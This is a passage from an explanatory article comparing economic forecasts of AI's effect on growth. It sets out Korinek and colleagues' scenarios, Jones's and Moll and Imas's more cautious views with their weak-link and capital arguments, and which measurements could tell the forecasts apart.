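The value of φ hardly affects these results, because a few years are too short for ideas to accumulate, but it would matter later. If φ were 1, the same increase in research would permanently raise the growth of ideas from 1.67 to about 2.2 percent a year. With the paper's value of about −1.9, the faster growth fades.

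Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound, because in their model new ideas do not improve AI itself. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme scenario, but that paper's model has no such feedback loop. The modellers assume larger gains from AI instead.

The paper also reports a survey of 10,980 US adults. The median answers imply an economy close to the substantial scenario, but opinions vary widely. About 30 percent of respondents expect AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expect it to at least halve the time.

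### Why Jones expects slower growth

Jones is more cautious in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026), which the journal's managing editor summarises in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026). Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers transformed the US economy, and some of them automated parts of research, yet income per person kept growing by about 2 percent a year. Perhaps it took all of these inventions just to keep growth at that rate. This history is a good reason to doubt that AI will change the trend, though none of the earlier technologies could do most cognitive work.

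In the article's version of the weak-link calculation described earlier, GDP would rise by only 19 percent if AI could do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work. This seems to conflict with the extreme scenario, which Jones also helped to write, where GDP rises by 32 percent even though AI does less than half of all cognitive work. The table shows why the results differ. It uses Korinek and colleagues' figures, in which cognitive work is 37 percent of the economy, and assumes that AI can do all of it in unlimited amounts. Each row adds one change to the row above.

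| Assumption | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| σ = 0.3, displaced workers stay idle, no extra capital | 1.2 times |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| Displaced workers move to other jobs | 2.1 times |
| Investors supply more capital | 5.7 times |

The first row is close to Jones's 19 percent. With a higher σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the remaining work limits output less. The largest change comes from adding capital, but the capital stock would have to reach about 4.5 times its level without AI. Building that much would take a long time, so the last row is of little use for predicting the next decade.

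The scenarios also differ from Jones and Tonetti's model in how much firms save when they automate. In that model, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues past trends. Firms switch a task to machines as soon as a machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing and the gain comes later, as the machine improves. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, by 2030 AI does each automated task for 26 to 55 percent less than a worker would, calculated at the wages and returns to capital that would hold without AI.

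Slow adoption makes such large savings more plausible. If AI has been cheaper than workers for years before a firm adopts it, the firm saves a lot at once. A country that is slow to adopt AI may grow more slowly at first but faster later, when its firms catch up.

Disagreement among experts seems to come more from their different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from their different beliefs about how fast AI will progress (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). Coey similarly attributes much of the gap between economists and AI optimists to weak links.

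### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas expect AI capabilities to keep growing explosively but think that growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that it is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. Their post gives their personal views and not those of their employers. (Imas also co-wrote the study of scientists' conversations with Google's Gemini described earlier.)

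They are responding to much higher predictions from people in the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could push economic growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* suggests 30 percent or more.

Moll and Imas accept that such growth is possible in theory if machines replace workers, but they argue that it requires five conditions to hold at once. The table compares these conditions with Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario:

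| Condition | What the extreme scenario assumes |
|---|---|
| Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy | AI does 30% of all work by 2030, but no physical work |
| People keep spending heavily on what AI automates | Remaining tasks hold back output, with σ at 0.5 |
| Firms invest, and someone buys the output | 56% more capital and no shortage of demand |
| AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value | No such incidents |
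| AI automates research, so technology advances explosively | Not needed: the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger |

The comparison suggests that not all five conditions are necessary. The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with hardly any acceleration in research and without automating physical work. Faster research matters more for sustaining high growth than for reaching it.

The second condition is about weak links. If AI makes output grow by 20 percent a year in industries that account for 30 percent of spending, those industries add 6 percentage points to annual economic growth. But as their products get cheaper, people may spend a larger share of their income on other things, such as care from a human nurse or a house in a good location. If the industries' share of spending falls to 10 percent, the same 20 percent growth adds only 2 points.

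The third condition may be the hardest to meet quickly. Korinek and colleagues' model omits the possibility that people who lose their jobs will spend less, which could make firms less willing to invest. In the extreme scenario, total pay is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. If they saved most of it and firms had no reason to invest the savings, output would grow more slowly than the model predicts.

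Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. Growth in the extreme scenario would narrowly exceed that limit in 2029. The bet is a weak test of their baseline, because they would also win it if growth reached 14 percent.

### When the data could tell the forecasts apart

Productivity figures alone will not soon show how fast AI could raise productivity. US productivity growth rose by 1.2 percentage points between the two periods that Bontadini and colleagues compare, mostly before generative AI was in wide use. Another increase of that size could therefore have causes other than generative AI. Korinek and colleagues note that AI's small effects on the labour market so far fit both a modest scenario and the early stages of an extreme one, since their scenarios diverge mainly after 2027.

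The share of work that people do with AI should distinguish the scenarios earlier. The paper's adoption curves put this share at about 2 percent at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and between 7 and 8 percent in the extreme one. Surveys that record only whether a firm uses AI, and not how much of its work is done with AI, cannot detect these differences.

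Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, propose watching two other figures: the share of national income that goes to owners of AI capital, and how fast the cost of using AI falls relative to other prices. Both are hard to measure. Many firms rent AI through cloud subscriptions, which national accounts often treat as a running cost rather than investment. Official price indexes also understate how quickly AI services improve. A few large developers make most of the investment, so national totals may reflect those developers more than the firms that use AI.

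The preliminary results are mixed. The price of AI services is falling fast enough to suggest that many more firms will adopt AI in the coming years. But the estimates of how firms combine AI with other inputs suggest that firms have not yet invested enough in reorganising their work to benefit fully, and that tasks AI does not do still limit output.
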